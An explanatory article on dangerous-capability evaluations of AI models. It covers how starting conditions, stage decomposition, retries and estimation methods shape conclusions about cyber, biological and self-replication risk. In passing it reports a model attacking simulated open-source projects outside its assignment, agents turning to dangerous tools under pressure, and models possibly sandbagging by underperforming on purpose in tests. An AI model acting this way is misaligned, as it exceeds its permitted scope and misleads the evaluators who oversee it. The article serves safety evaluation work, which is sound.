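# How starting conditions and task decomposition affect conclusions about dangerous AI capabilities

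## What a capability test assumes and how it divides a task

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do work that would help a person, or the model itself, cause serious harm. Most such tests concern break-ins to computer networks, biological and chemical weapons, or models that operate beyond human control, for instance by copying themselves to new machines. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for combining such tests into a single profile, traces the practice to a 2023 proposal by Shevlane and colleagues, which Phuong and colleagues turned into actual tests a year later. Developers now run these evaluations before they release a model, as do government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule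 out, from the test results, that the models might help novices develop biological weapons.

Few of these tests run a whole attack or project from nothing, because doing so for real would be illegal and unethical, and a complete simulation is expensive. Instead, evaluators give the model a starting condition, meaning everything it has before the test begins: access, credentials, information, tools, a goal and a budget. Often they also divide the work into stages and score each one. Bengio and colleagues define capabilities as the tasks a system can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions", and a test result is hard to interpret without knowing those conditions. For example, taking over a network from an employee's laptop, with the password, is a different task from taking it over from the open internet.

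### From a threat to a claim about risk

Suppose evaluators worry that a criminal gang of modest skill could use a model to encrypt a hospital's files for ransom. This threat scenario consists of an attacker, a harmful outcome and a route between them. The evaluators cannot attack a real hospital, so they give the model a proxy task, which is to attack a small network built to resemble a hospital's. The model encrypts the file server in four runs out of ten. From that result the evaluators draw a claim about risk, perhaps that the gang could now carry out an attack that it could not have carried out last year.

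Without the scenario, the four runs out of ten show only how the software performs. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, treats an impressive skill as a dangerous capability when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. The guide compares an attacker's money, expertise, materials and contacts to rungs already on a ladder, to which a model adds some of the missing ones. A novice and a state laboratory start at different heights, so the same model raises them by different amounts. Not every evaluator works from a scenario. In AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, a summary of talks among nine countries and the European Union, the members agree that evaluators must specify what they are testing for before they begin. They leave open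 whether a test needs a "risk model", an explicit theory of how the measured trait could lead to harm.

Even when the scenario is clear, a proxy task may be a poor predictor of real-world performance. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, give the example of a model that answers 60% of the questions in a standard cybersecurity set. It will probably do about as well on further questions from that set, but the score is a less reliable guide to its performance in real attacks, which are not drawn from the set. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) adds that proxy tasks are especially unreliable predictors where people and AI work together. Proxy tasks can understate danger as well as overstate it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) points out that several moderate abilities may support effective action once someone combines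 them in a suitable workflow, so moderate scores on separate tests do not prove that a model is safe.

Barnett and Thiergart also argue that a success is stronger evidence than a failure, because a success sets a lower bound on what the model can do, while a failure might have become a success with better prompts, better tools or further training. This is sound, but the lower bound holds only under the starting condition of the test. If a model is given a stolen password and uses it to take over a network, the test doesn't show whether the model could have stolen the password itself. So a single test can overstate a model's ability because the evaluators gave it too much help, and also understate it because they didn't get the model's best performance.

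### Chains and their stages

A chain is the sequence of stages that must succeed for the harmful outcome to occur. The best-known chain in cybersecurity comes from the defence company Lockheed Martin. In its seven stages, the attacker studies the target (reconnaissance), prepares a malicious tool (weaponization), gets it to the victim (delivery), uses it to trigger a flaw (exploitation), plants software that stays in place (installation), controls that software remotely (command and control), and then steals, spies or destroys (actions on objectives). *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) uses this chain to organise tests at Google DeepMind.

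For most purposes, a network attack can be divided into three phases: initial access, movement inside the network, and the final objective. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour, distinguishes tactics, which are goals, from techniques, which are ways to reach them. Initial Access is one of its tactics. MITRE ATT&CK's *Exploit Public-Facing Application* (2018) describes one technique for achieving it, which is to exploit a bug or misconfiguration in an internet-facing machine, such as a web server, database or router. Another is to trick an employee with a deceptive email. Either technique can give the attacker a foothold, a position inside the network from which the attack can continue. Whether a test begins before or after the attacker gains this foothold greatly affects what its results show. AISI's larger simulations measure what models can do after gaining initial access,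 according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

A biological weapons project also has a chain of broad phases: planning, obtaining materials, laboratory work, and release. Only planning consists entirely of information. CSIS notes that a model can give sophisticated laboratory guidance but cannot yet replace the materials and physical experiments. A written test therefore cannot include the hands-on work.

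To copy itself to a new machine, a model might need to obtain money or computing power, gain control of the machine, transfer its files, start the copy and keep it running. *ANCHOR* (2026), a framework for auditing AI agents, cites work by Pan and colleagues in which 11 of 32 systems could replicate themselves. This count is hard to interpret without knowing which of these stages the testers had completed beforehand.

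A decomposition is the evaluator's division of a chain into parts. In a stage test, the model starts as if the earlier stages were already complete. It often continues from a golden solution, which is a correct completion of those stages written by a person. In an end-to-end run, the model attempts the whole chain and works from its own earlier results, including any mistakes. Stage tests yield conditional success rates, which are how often a stage succeeds when the stages before it have succeeded. Multiplying these rates gives the success rate for the whole chain only under certain assumptions.

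Much early cyber testing used capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver exploits a weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text. They are cheap, they isolate a skill, and a computer can mark them. In his talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Mahmoud Ghanem (2025) described such challenges as unrealistic, too simple, and poor at representing defenders' monitoring. AISI therefore built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising or testing attacks.

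Evaluators can't test every stage of every attack chain, so Rodriguez and colleagues look for the bottleneck, the stage that most limits a given attacker's success. They examined more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, drew up seven typical kinds of attack, and used incident data and experts' cost estimates to find the stages that attackers find slow or expensive. They then chose tests for those stages, reasoning that AI changes the danger most where it makes such stages faster or cheaper. The method saves effort, but it relies on estimates that Rodriguez and colleagues call subjective and dependent on context, and evaluators will test the wrong stages if those estimates are wrong.

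### What the evaluator chooses

A standard formula from psychometrics, the science of measuring mental abilities, helps to show what a change of starting condition does. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, apply it to AI models:

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the task, and a sets how steeply the chance of success rises as ability passes difficulty. The symbol σ stands for the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is one half. Giving the model a password lowers b but doesn't change θ. Two teams could therefore test the same model and correctly report success rates of 20% and 80% if only one team supplied the password.

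**Access and credentials.** Giving a model a foothold or a login removes initial access from the test and so raises the success rate. Evaluators do this because testing deceptive emails requires human targets, and because they can't learn what a model would do inside a system if it never gets in. The assumption is fair to the extent that real attackers can buy or steal access. A test can also give a model too little access by sealing the network, which withholds public attack code, software downloads and rented servers that a real attacker has. AISI gives models open internet access to match what a capable human attacker could do, as it explained in its account of a July 2026 incident in which data left one of its testing systems. Other evaluators keep their networks sealed to prevent such incidents.

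**Information about the target.** Hints, network maps and source code make the task easier, and evaluators supply them to save time or to test a later skill on its own. Capture-the-flag challenges also implicitly tell the attacker that there is a weakness to find, because someone has planted one. The range in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) has no deliberate route to compromise. Invented targets can be harder than real ones in one respect, since a fictional company has no staff, suppliers or history for an attacker to research.

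**How explicit the goal is.** Telling a model plainly to take over the network means it doesn't have to choose a goal, and keeps evaluators from mistaking a refusal for inability. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, on a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, limits its findings to tests where the model "was explicitly directed and given network access to do so". Instructions that prescribe a method can instead make the task harder by ruling out a better one. Evaluators often also switch off the developer's safety filters to measure the model's underlying ability. The score then overstates what an ordinary customer could get from the model, though perhaps not what someone with a stolen copy could.

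Giving a model too few tools or too small a budget is the most common way to underestimate it. Barnett and Thiergart describe a 2024 test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of memory flaws; with better supporting software, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when it could retry. Money is the usual constraint. AISI capped its network simulations at 100 million tokens per run (a token is a fragment of text, often a short word) and found that Mythos Preview was still improving at the cap. Generous tools and budgets can also mislead if the threat scenario involves a novice who could neither build the software nor pay to run it. The members of the international network accept testing for either best-case performance or performance in expected use, provided that evaluators choose the one that suits their purpose.

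Most simulated networks have no defenders monitoring them. AISI's range for Mythos Preview had no active defenders and did not penalise the model for actions that would have set off alarms. This makes the target easier to attack, and AISI declined to conclude that the model could attack well-defended systems. A network without defenders is cheaper to build and gives every model the same conditions, whereas live defenders would make conditions vary. It is also a tolerable approximation of the networks of the many small organisations that have no security staff.

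Evaluators can give partial credit for the stages a model completes, or count only the final outcome. On AISI's 32-step range, Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and finished the chain in 3 of 10 attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and never finished. Under outcome scoring, Opus 4.6 gets zero, the same as a model that could not complete the first step. Partial credit makes it look halfway to a takeover, though the remaining steps may be the hard ones. Outcome scoring can also hide a skill completely. Mythos Preview failed a second range, built around industrial control equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary office network it had to get through first. AISI rightly did not treat this failure as evidence about industrial systems.

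The way evaluators count repeated attempts also matters. Irregular, a company that tests models' offensive skills, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 separate, well-defined challenges and succeeded 59% of the time on longer attack scenarios. Some of this gap may come from the scoring rather than the difficulty of joining stages together, because the first figure counts any challenge the model solved at least once, while the second is an average success rate.

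### Three claims that need different evidence

People use the same test results to support three claims. The stage claim is that the model can complete one stage, given a suitable start. The chain claim is that the model can complete the whole chain alone. The uplift claim is that the model raises a particular attacker's chance of success.

Stage tests support the stage claim but only weakly support the chain claim, because in a real attack the model has to deal with its own earlier errors without being given a golden solution. End-to-end runs directly test the chain claim, for the part of the chain they include. Neither kind of test settles the uplift claim, which is about how much the model helps a person. A model that fails to complete the chain alone may still provide a great deal of uplift if a human can get it past the two stages where it fails. If an intelligence agency could already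 complete the chain, a model that can do so may add only speed and volume, which Rodriguez and colleagues treat as a separate kind of uplift.

To measure uplift, researchers compare people who have the model with people who have only existing tools, such as internet search. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) finds that use of the word varies widely. The research institute RAND applies it to any gain in human performance from AI access, AISI ties it to harmful tasks by bad actors, and OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model version over another, which involves no people. Developers' safety policies set a demanding standard. According to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, they largely require that the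 users be non-experts, that the help enable reliable production and deployment of a weapon, and that the model give expert-level instruction with a material effect.

Uplift at one stage of a task may not carry through to the end. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. It also cites a laboratory trial with 153 participants that found no significant effect of AI on completing a multistage task. Both results can be true because the study assessed written protocols, while the trial tested laboratory work.

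### Can it, and would it

All three claims are about capability, what a model can do when someone tells it to. Propensity is what a model tends to do, including when nobody has told it to. The difference affects how one measures it. More capability always helps with a task, whereas Romero-Alvarado and colleagues point out that a tendency can be too weak or too strong. Offer a model a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 or a 1% chance of $500. The middle option has the highest expected value, and both a timid model and a reckless one will miss it. Their formula for propensity therefore multiplies two logistic curves, one rising and one falling:

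P(success) ∝ σ(a(θ − b₁)) × σ(a(b₂ − θ))

Now θ is the strength of the tendency, and success is likely only when θ is between the lower limit b₁ and the upper limit b₂. As b₂ goes to infinity, the formula reduces to the ordinary capability formula.

In a capability test, evaluators give the model a goal and measure its ability to achieve it. Propensity tests instead start by supplying the ability. *PropensityBench* (2025) gives agents simulated dangerous tools for cyber, biological, chemical and self-replication tasks, and measures how often they resort to these tools under pressure to finish an assignment. The wording of the instructions can greatly affect the results. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes trials in which the model targeted simulated software projects outside its assignment. It did so in 60 of 499 samples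 when the instructions left open whether it could use the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they prohibited internet use.

The European Union's code of practice for AI developers distinguishes a model's capabilities from its propensities and its "affordances", roughly the access and tools it has in use. Providers must consider all three, according to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. How much propensity matters depends on the threat scenario. A criminal who uses a model supplies the goal, so a test that gives the model an explicit instruction reflects the threat fairly well. If the worry is that a model will replicate or attack unprompted, the same instruction assumes that the model would try to do so, which is part of what needs to be established. An explicit instruction also does not guarantee an accurate measure of ability. Barnett and Thiergart warn that a model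 might recognise a test and underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Evaluators would then mistake a propensity for a lack of capability.

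## What success at each stage implies about the whole chain

### The chain rule

The probability that a model completes a whole chain is the product of its conditional success rates. If Sᵢ stands for success at stage i, a chain of n stages succeeds with probability

P(S₁ and S₂ and … and Sₙ) = P(S₁) × P(S₂ | S₁) × … × P(Sₙ | S₁, …, Sₙ₋₁)

where the vertical bar means "given that". This is the chain rule of probability, and it holds however the stages relate to one another. Imagine a model that breaks into half of the networks it attacks, takes over an administrator's account in 40% of the networks it has entered, and encrypts the files in 75% of the networks where it has that account. It completes the attack in 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.75 = 15% of cases.

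The 40% must be the success rate in networks that the model itself has entered, starting from the state in which it left them. That state includes what it learned on the way in, any alarms it set off, its half-finished work and the remaining budget. Statisticians do the same when they estimate the chance of rare events. Multi-level splitting, a technique from 1951 that *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018) applies to neural networks, starts each level from samples that passed the level before.

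A stage test usually starts every run from the same clean state, so the success rate it measures may differ from the one the chain rule requires, which is the rate given success at all earlier stages. Evaluators who multiply the measured rates can overestimate or underestimate the chance of completing the whole chain.

### When evaluators measure the stages separately

Take five stages, each with a success rate of 0.9. If the stages are independent, so that success at one is no guide to success at another, the chain succeeds with probability 0.9⁵ = 0.59. Without independence, the five rates only narrow the answer to a range. Each stage fails in 10% of attempts. If no attempt would fail at more than one stage, the failures spoil 50% of attempts and the chain succeeds in the other half. If the same unlucky tenth of attempts accounts for every failure, the chain succeeds 90% of the time. These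 limits are the Fréchet bounds, after the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet:

max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(chain) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ)

If a model succeeds at each of five stages with probability 0.8, its probability of completing the whole chain could be anywhere from 0 to 0.8, and would be 0.33 if the stages were independent. With more stages, even a higher success rate at each one leaves a wide range: for ten stages at 0.9, it is 0 to 0.9.

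The extremes are unlikely in practice, but independence is not a safe middle assumption, because targets differ in difficulty. Suppose half of all targets are easy, with a success rate of 1.0 at each stage, and half are hard, with a rate of 0.6. Each stage then averages 0.8. The chain succeeds every time on the easy targets and 0.6⁵ = 8% of the time on the hard ones, so the overall success rate is 54%, compared with the 33% obtained by multiplying the stage averages.

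The difference arises because hard targets drop out, leaving mostly easy ones for the later stages. In this example, the conditional success rates rise from 0.80 at the first stage to 0.85, 0.89, 0.93 and 0.95, even though the model does not improve as it goes along. An attacker who can recognise the easy targets in advance succeeds every time.

Variation between companies can also make the attacker's true success rate lower than the product of the average rates. One company may spend its security budget on the perimeter and neglect the interior, while another does the reverse. If the model's success rates are 60% for entry and 100% for movement inside the network at the first company, and the reverse at the second, each stage averages 80%. Assuming independence gives an overall rate of 64%, but the true rate is 60%. It seems more common for both stages to be easy or both hard at the same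 company, since a badly run network tends to be weak throughout. If so, multiplying average rates understates the danger more often than it overstates it.

The Fréchet bounds assume that each stage keeps the same success rate inside the chain as it had in its own test. Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, found that this assumption can fail even when the tasks are unrelated. They selected questions that a model answered correctly in all three separate attempts, then put several of them into one prompt. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 lost about 7 percentage points of accuracy per question when it answered ten graduate-level science questions together, and smaller open models lost more.

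The cause seems to be that models reason less about each question when they receive more questions at once. For a typical model and dataset, reasoning per question fell roughly in proportion to k⁻⁰·⁵⁴, where k is the number of questions, so ten questions together received less than 30% as much reasoning each as they did alone. Performance fell most on questions that needed long reasoning and hardly at all on those that needed little. An agent that works through an attack over many separate turns may not reduce its reasoning in this way, so evaluators cannot use the 7 points to correct cyber test results. The experiment does show that a chain can succeed less often than the lower Fréchet bound, if evaluators calculate that bound from tests of the stages in isolation.

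### The effect of granting a stage

Now suppose the first stage succeeds with probability 0.1 and each of the other four with probability 0.9, given success at the stages before. The whole chain then succeeds with probability 0.1 × 0.9⁴ = 0.066. If the evaluators grant the first stage, for instance by supplying a foothold, the measured success rate is 0.9⁴ = 0.66, so this choice of starting condition raises the result tenfold.

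In general, granting a stage with success rate p multiplies the overall success rate by 1/p, provided that the later rates stay the same. Granting a stage that succeeds nine times in ten barely changes the overall rate, while granting the bottleneck can turn a model that almost always fails into one that usually succeeds. The number of stages granted is therefore a poor guide to how much help the evaluators gave. In this example, the one stage granted out of five contained nearly all of the difficulty.

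The right estimate is 0.66 for a criminal who already has a password and 0.066 for one who has to get in unaided.

Granting a stage also changes which targets the later stages are tested on. If evaluators grant entry to every target in the earlier mixture of easy and hard ones, the model completes the remaining four stages 56% of the time, which only slightly overstates its 54% success rate on the whole chain. Multiplying the 56% by the 0.8 success rate for entry gives 45%, which is too low. The test included hard networks that the model would never have entered by itself, so it underestimated how well the model does in the networks it can enter.

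### Retries and alternative routes

Attackers can try more than once. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) uses the standard name for this quantity, pass@k. With p = 0.066, pass@20 is 0.74. A model that fails fourteen times out of fifteen in a test may therefore be a serious threat if an attacker can run it twenty times.

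Repeated attempts at the same task are seldom independent. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined repeated runs by 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks collected by METR, a research non-profit. A statistical model that predicted success from task length, and treated runs as independent, implied that a system's runs on a given task would all succeed or all fail in about 60% of cases. The actual figure was 83%. Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, so a system tends to solve a given task every time or never.

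Some recent models show a strong version of this pattern, solving a task almost every time or not at all. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark of agents that operate a computer through its screen, includes a test in which GPT-6 Astra attempted 50 tasks five times each. It solved 42 of them every time, two of them four times out of five, and six never. Its average success rate was 87%, and it solved only 88% of the tasks at least once in five attempts. If every attempt had independently had an 87% chance of success, whatever the task, five attempts would have solved practically all of them.

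Weaker models gain more from repeated attempts. In *CausalDS* (2026), which tests reasoning about cause and effect on data-science tasks, giving Astra ten attempts hardly changed its success rate. On the tasks with yes-or-no outcomes, the open Chinese models GLM 5.3 and Qwen 3.6 35B came close to Astra's rate with about five attempts. So single runs can exaggerate the gap between a leading model and a freely downloadable one, at least for an attacker who can tell which attempt worked.

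The benefit of retrying also depends on whether the attacker can switch targets. Suppose the model always defeats 6.6% of targets and never defeats the rest, which gives the same average of 0.066. Twenty attempts on one randomly chosen target would still have a 0.066 probability of success. Twenty attempts on different randomly chosen targets would have a 0.74 probability of at least one success, because each new target might be one the model can defeat. The formula therefore suits a ransomware gang that will take money from any hospital better than an intelligence service that wants the files of one ministry. It also leaves out the possibility that defenders may notice failed attempts and attackers may learn from them.

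Attackers may not have to start over after a failure. Suppose a chain has five stages, and each attempt at a stage independently has a 90% chance of success. An attacker who gets two attempts at the whole chain completes it at least once 83% of the time, while one who can retry each failed stage once and continue from there completes it 95% of the time. A test's starting conditions therefore include whether it allows such retries, which depends on the budget and on whether a failed step ends the run.

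Alternative routes have a similar effect. If a model can enter a network by exploiting a software flaw with probability 0.1, or independently by deceiving an employee with probability 0.3, it gets in with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.37. The chain then succeeds 24% of the time. An evaluator whose decomposition includes only the software flaw would report 6.6%.

### Four ways to estimate a rare success

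Despite these problems, evaluators have a good reason to divide a task into stages, because they can't easily measure a rare success directly. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed four methods, to be tried in order until one gives a useful estimate. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) later analysed and tested the second and third.

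The baseline method is end-to-end sampling, in which evaluators run the model on the whole task N times and divide the number of successes by N. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average, but difficult tasks require many runs, and some take hours per run. If the model's success rate is 1 in 400, evaluators need 400 runs on average to see one success, and 100 runs will produce none 78% of the time.

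If no run succeeds, the evaluators use milestones, which are subtasks in a fixed order. They run each milestone many times as a stage test, starting from a golden solution, and multiply the success rates. The method assumes that completing the task requires passing every milestone in order.

When a model can't get past a milestone, a human expert helps it, and the evaluators measure how much help it needed. In this method, called expert best-of-N, the model proposes N possible next actions at each step. Software sorts them from most to least probable according to the model, and the expert reads down the list and picks the first one that seems to make progress. Picking the action at position i counts as log₂(i(i + 1)) bits of help, where a bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer.

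The formula comes from information theory, in which identifying an option of probability q takes −log₂(q) bits. Phuong and colleagues assigned the option at position i a probability of 1/(i(i + 1)), that is, 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on. These fractions add up to 1 over an endless list, and they make an unlikely choice cost more than a likely one. To turn the total cost back into a chance of unaided success, the evaluators raise 2 to the power of minus the number of bits, which gives

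P(success) ≈ 1/(i₁(i₁ + 1)) × 1/(i₂(i₂ + 1)) × … × 1/(iₖ(iₖ + 1))

If an expert picks the first option at one step, the third at the next and the second at the last, the expert's help totals 1 + 3.6 + 2.6 = 7.2 bits. The estimated chance that the model would have succeeded alone is 1/(2 × 12 × 6), or 0.7%.

The last resort uses a golden solution to the task itself, written by a person. The evaluators calculate the probability that the model would have produced each token of that solution, then multiply these probabilities to get a lower limit on the success rate. This limit can be many orders of magnitude too low, because it counts only one wording of one route to success.

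### How well the estimates match reality

The milestone method does reduce random error. The same researchers simulated a task with two milestones, each with a success rate of 1 in 20, so the whole task succeeds once in 400 attempts. They compared 100 end-to-end runs with 100 runs of each milestone. The two take about the same amount of work because each milestone is only part of the task. The variance of the milestone estimate (how widely it scatters around its average) was 9.5 times lower than that of the end-to-end estimate. In an end-to-end test, about 95 of the 100 runs fail at the first milestone and provide no data on the second.

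An approximate formula shows how the benefit grows. If p is the success rate for the whole task and pᵢ the rate for milestone i, the two variances with N runs are

end-to-end: (p²/N) × (1/p − 1)

milestones: (p²/N) × [(1/p₁ − 1) + … + (1/pₙ − 1)]

For the simulated task, the last factor is 399 in the first line and 38 in the second. The gap between a product and a sum of this kind grows as success becomes rarer, so milestones help most where the danger is hardest to measure. In further simulations, most of the gain came from the first few milestones, and eight worked nearly as well as sixteen.

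A low-variance estimate can still be wrong on average, so Højmark and colleagues tried the methods on ten real tasks. Several came from GAIA, a set of questions for AI assistants. The tasks included following clues through a series of folders, debugging a program and calculating the volume of a quantity of freon. The researchers chose tasks whose steps depend strongly on one another, which should favour the method. They ran GPT-4o or the weaker GPT-3.5 100 times on each whole task and 100 times on each milestone. They usually started each later milestone from a randomly chosen successful run of the previous one, rather than from a golden solution, which is closer to what the chain rule requires.

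They then graded the end-to-end runs in two ways. Under strict grading, a run counted only if the model submitted the right answer to every milestone in the right order. The milestone estimates fitted well, and the true rate fell outside the 97.5% interval for only one task. When only the final answer counted, it fell outside for seven of the ten, and the estimate was too low each time. Five of the tasks show the range of results:

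| Task | Milestone estimate | True rate, order enforced | True rate, final answer only | Expert best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clues in folders | 39% | 46% | 79% | 0.4% |
| Freon volume | 56% | 58% | 91% | 0.2% |
| Secret Santa puzzle | 32% | 38% | 48% | 1.7% |
| Repeated doubling | 95% | 96% | 96% | 0.4% |
| Changing a script twice | 0.1% | 1% | 3% | 0.8% |

The models often reached the right answer by routes that the milestones excluded. In one problem, the researchers expected a speed in kilometres per hour, but the model worked in marathons per hour. In another, a milestone had twelve possible answers, so a model that had failed the earlier steps could still guess it one time in twelve. Sometimes a model completed a milestone but did not report it. Real attackers care only about the outcome, so grading the final answer matches most threat scenarios better, and a decomposition that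 requires one route will tend to understate the danger.

A fixed sequence of stages fits some tasks better than others. Phuong and colleagues tested whether a model could set up a Bitcoin wallet by downloading the software, creating the wallet and generating an address, and it is hard to think of another order. But they struggled to define any milestones for a self-spreading computer worm. Taking over a large network is probably more like the worm, since a large network usually has several weaknesses that an attacker could exploit in any order.

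The script task shows that the choice of starting state can also cause errors. Only seven of 100 runs passed its first milestone, and those seven produced poor work. Starting the second milestone from that work gave an estimate of 0.1% for the whole task. When the researchers started it from a golden solution, the estimate rose to 4.3%, about four times the measured rate of 1%, because a person's tidy script was easier to continue than the model's own. The measured rate is itself uncertain, since it rests on a single success in 100 runs, and the true rate could plausibly be as high as 5%. The researchers also report that golden solutions biased results in both directions in early trials. Unfamiliar work may be harder for a model to continue, even when the work is correct.

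Expert best-of-N did much worse. It underestimated the success rate on all ten tasks, and its estimates showed little relation to the true rates. In the doubling task, where the model submits a number, doubles it and submits it again, GPT-3.5 succeeded 96% of the time, but the method estimated 0.4%. The formula counts at least one bit for every step, however easy, so each step at least halves the estimate. Ten trivial steps reduce a certain success to 1 in 1,024. Adjusting the estimates afterwards can't fix this, because evaluators could add trivial steps to an easy task until its total bits equalled those of a hard one, and the same score would then stand for two very different success rates.

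The researchers proposed an alternative in which the expert counts how many of the sampled actions at each step make progress, and the evaluators multiply those fractions. An easy step then barely lowers the estimate. This method gave 98% for the doubling task, but for the freon task it gave 24% when the true figure was 91%, because it assumes that an action that makes no immediate progress can never lead to success.

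Højmark and colleagues concluded that both of Phuong and colleagues' methods significantly underestimate the true rate. Underestimation is the more dangerous error in a safety test because it can make a capable model look harmless. This finding may not hold for stage tests in general, because the tasks were short, most had two or three milestones, and the researchers mostly avoided golden solutions. Errors can build up more in longer chains, and a test that starts each stage afresh removes them, which could make it overestimate the true rate.

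### How errors build up over long tasks

The simplest account of long tasks treats failure like radioactive decay. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. Survival analysts call such a rate of failure a hazard. A constant hazard means that the success rate falls exponentially with the length of the task:

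P(success) = 0.5^(t/T₅₀)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and T₅₀ is the agent's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The horizon acts as a half-life, so doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent that completes a day's work half the time will complete two days' work a quarter of the time. The agent can be highly reliable only on much shorter tasks. Its 80% horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon, its 90% horizon about a seventh, and its 99% horizon about a seventieth.

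This would be the result if every task consisted of many small steps, all of which had to succeed, with independent failures and no recovery. It is thus the five-stage calculation with many more stages. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derived the corresponding formula for steps. If each step succeeds with probability p, the number of steps that a model can complete with probability s is

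H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps in a row, and at 99.9% that rises to 693 steps. The gain of 0.9 percentage points would barely show up in a stage test, but it makes the achievable chain ten times longer. Evaluators who see stage scores level off near 100% could easily miss a large increase in danger.

Ord's model, which assumes a constant hazard, fitted the first data fairly well, though not perfectly. METR had timed people on 170 tasks, most of them in software, and run AI agents on the same tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, whereas a constant hazard predicts about three times. People also departed from the model's curve. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which implies 6% at twelve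 hours, but their actual success rate at that length was above 20%.

In February 2026, Ord withdrew the hypothesis. A new analysis of METR's data had used the Weibull distribution, which adds a shape parameter k to the constant-hazard model:

P(success) = 0.5^((t/T₅₀)^k)

If k is 1, the hazard is constant. If k is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on, so an agent that has survived the beginning is more likely to survive the next hour. The estimates were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people, and Ord accepted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that hazards probably decline. On a task four times as long as its horizon, an agent succeeds 6% of the time if k is 1 and 20% of the time if k is 0.6. On a task a tenth as long as its horizon, it succeeds 93% of the time if k is 1 and 84% of the time if k is 0.6. The constant-hazard model therefore understates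 the chance that an agent completes a very long operation and overstates its reliability on short ones.

But the hazard can appear to fall in data from many tasks even if it doesn't fall within any of them, as Ord noted in 2025. In the mixture of easy and hard targets, the conditional success rate rose from 0.80 to 0.95, although the rate on each target never changed. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that the same problem affects time-horizon curves. A curve that suggests a falling hazard could also come from tasks whose hazards are constant but differ from one another, or even from tasks whose hazards rise. Measuring the curve more precisely can't rule out a rising hazard.

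Repeated runs of the same task help show whether the hazard changes during the task. If the hazard is constant, the chance that two runs both succeed equals the chance that one run succeeds on a task twice as long, even if tasks differ in difficulty. If the hazard rises during a task, the equivalent single task is less than twice as long. Zhao applied this reasoning to two releases of METR's data and found no evidence that hazards fall. In the older release, the estimates for all five leading models indicated a rising hazard. In the newer release, evidence of a rising hazard depended on which data were included, and it disappeared for all ten leading models on tasks whose human times METR had measured rather than estimated.

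All these readings depend on the opening steps of a long task being as easy as the same steps in a short task. To test this, Zhao gave the open model Qwen3-8B chains of simple sums, in which each answer feeds into the next. Each of 100 problems had a 24-step version and a 48-step version that began with the same 24 steps, and the model attempted each version eight times. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, and in 573 of 800 when they were the first half of a longer one. The difference was twice as large for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which was tested at 48 and 96 steps. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt accounted for most of the effect in Qwen3-8B and about half in gpt-oss-20b.

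Zhao also gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct value at step 24, and the error rate dropped back to that of the short task. Evaluators who start a stage test from a golden solution are likewise measuring the success rate of a short task. That rate may be well above the rate for the same stage at the end of a long run. The models in the experiment were small and did arithmetic without tools, so the size of the effect could be quite different in a cyberattack.

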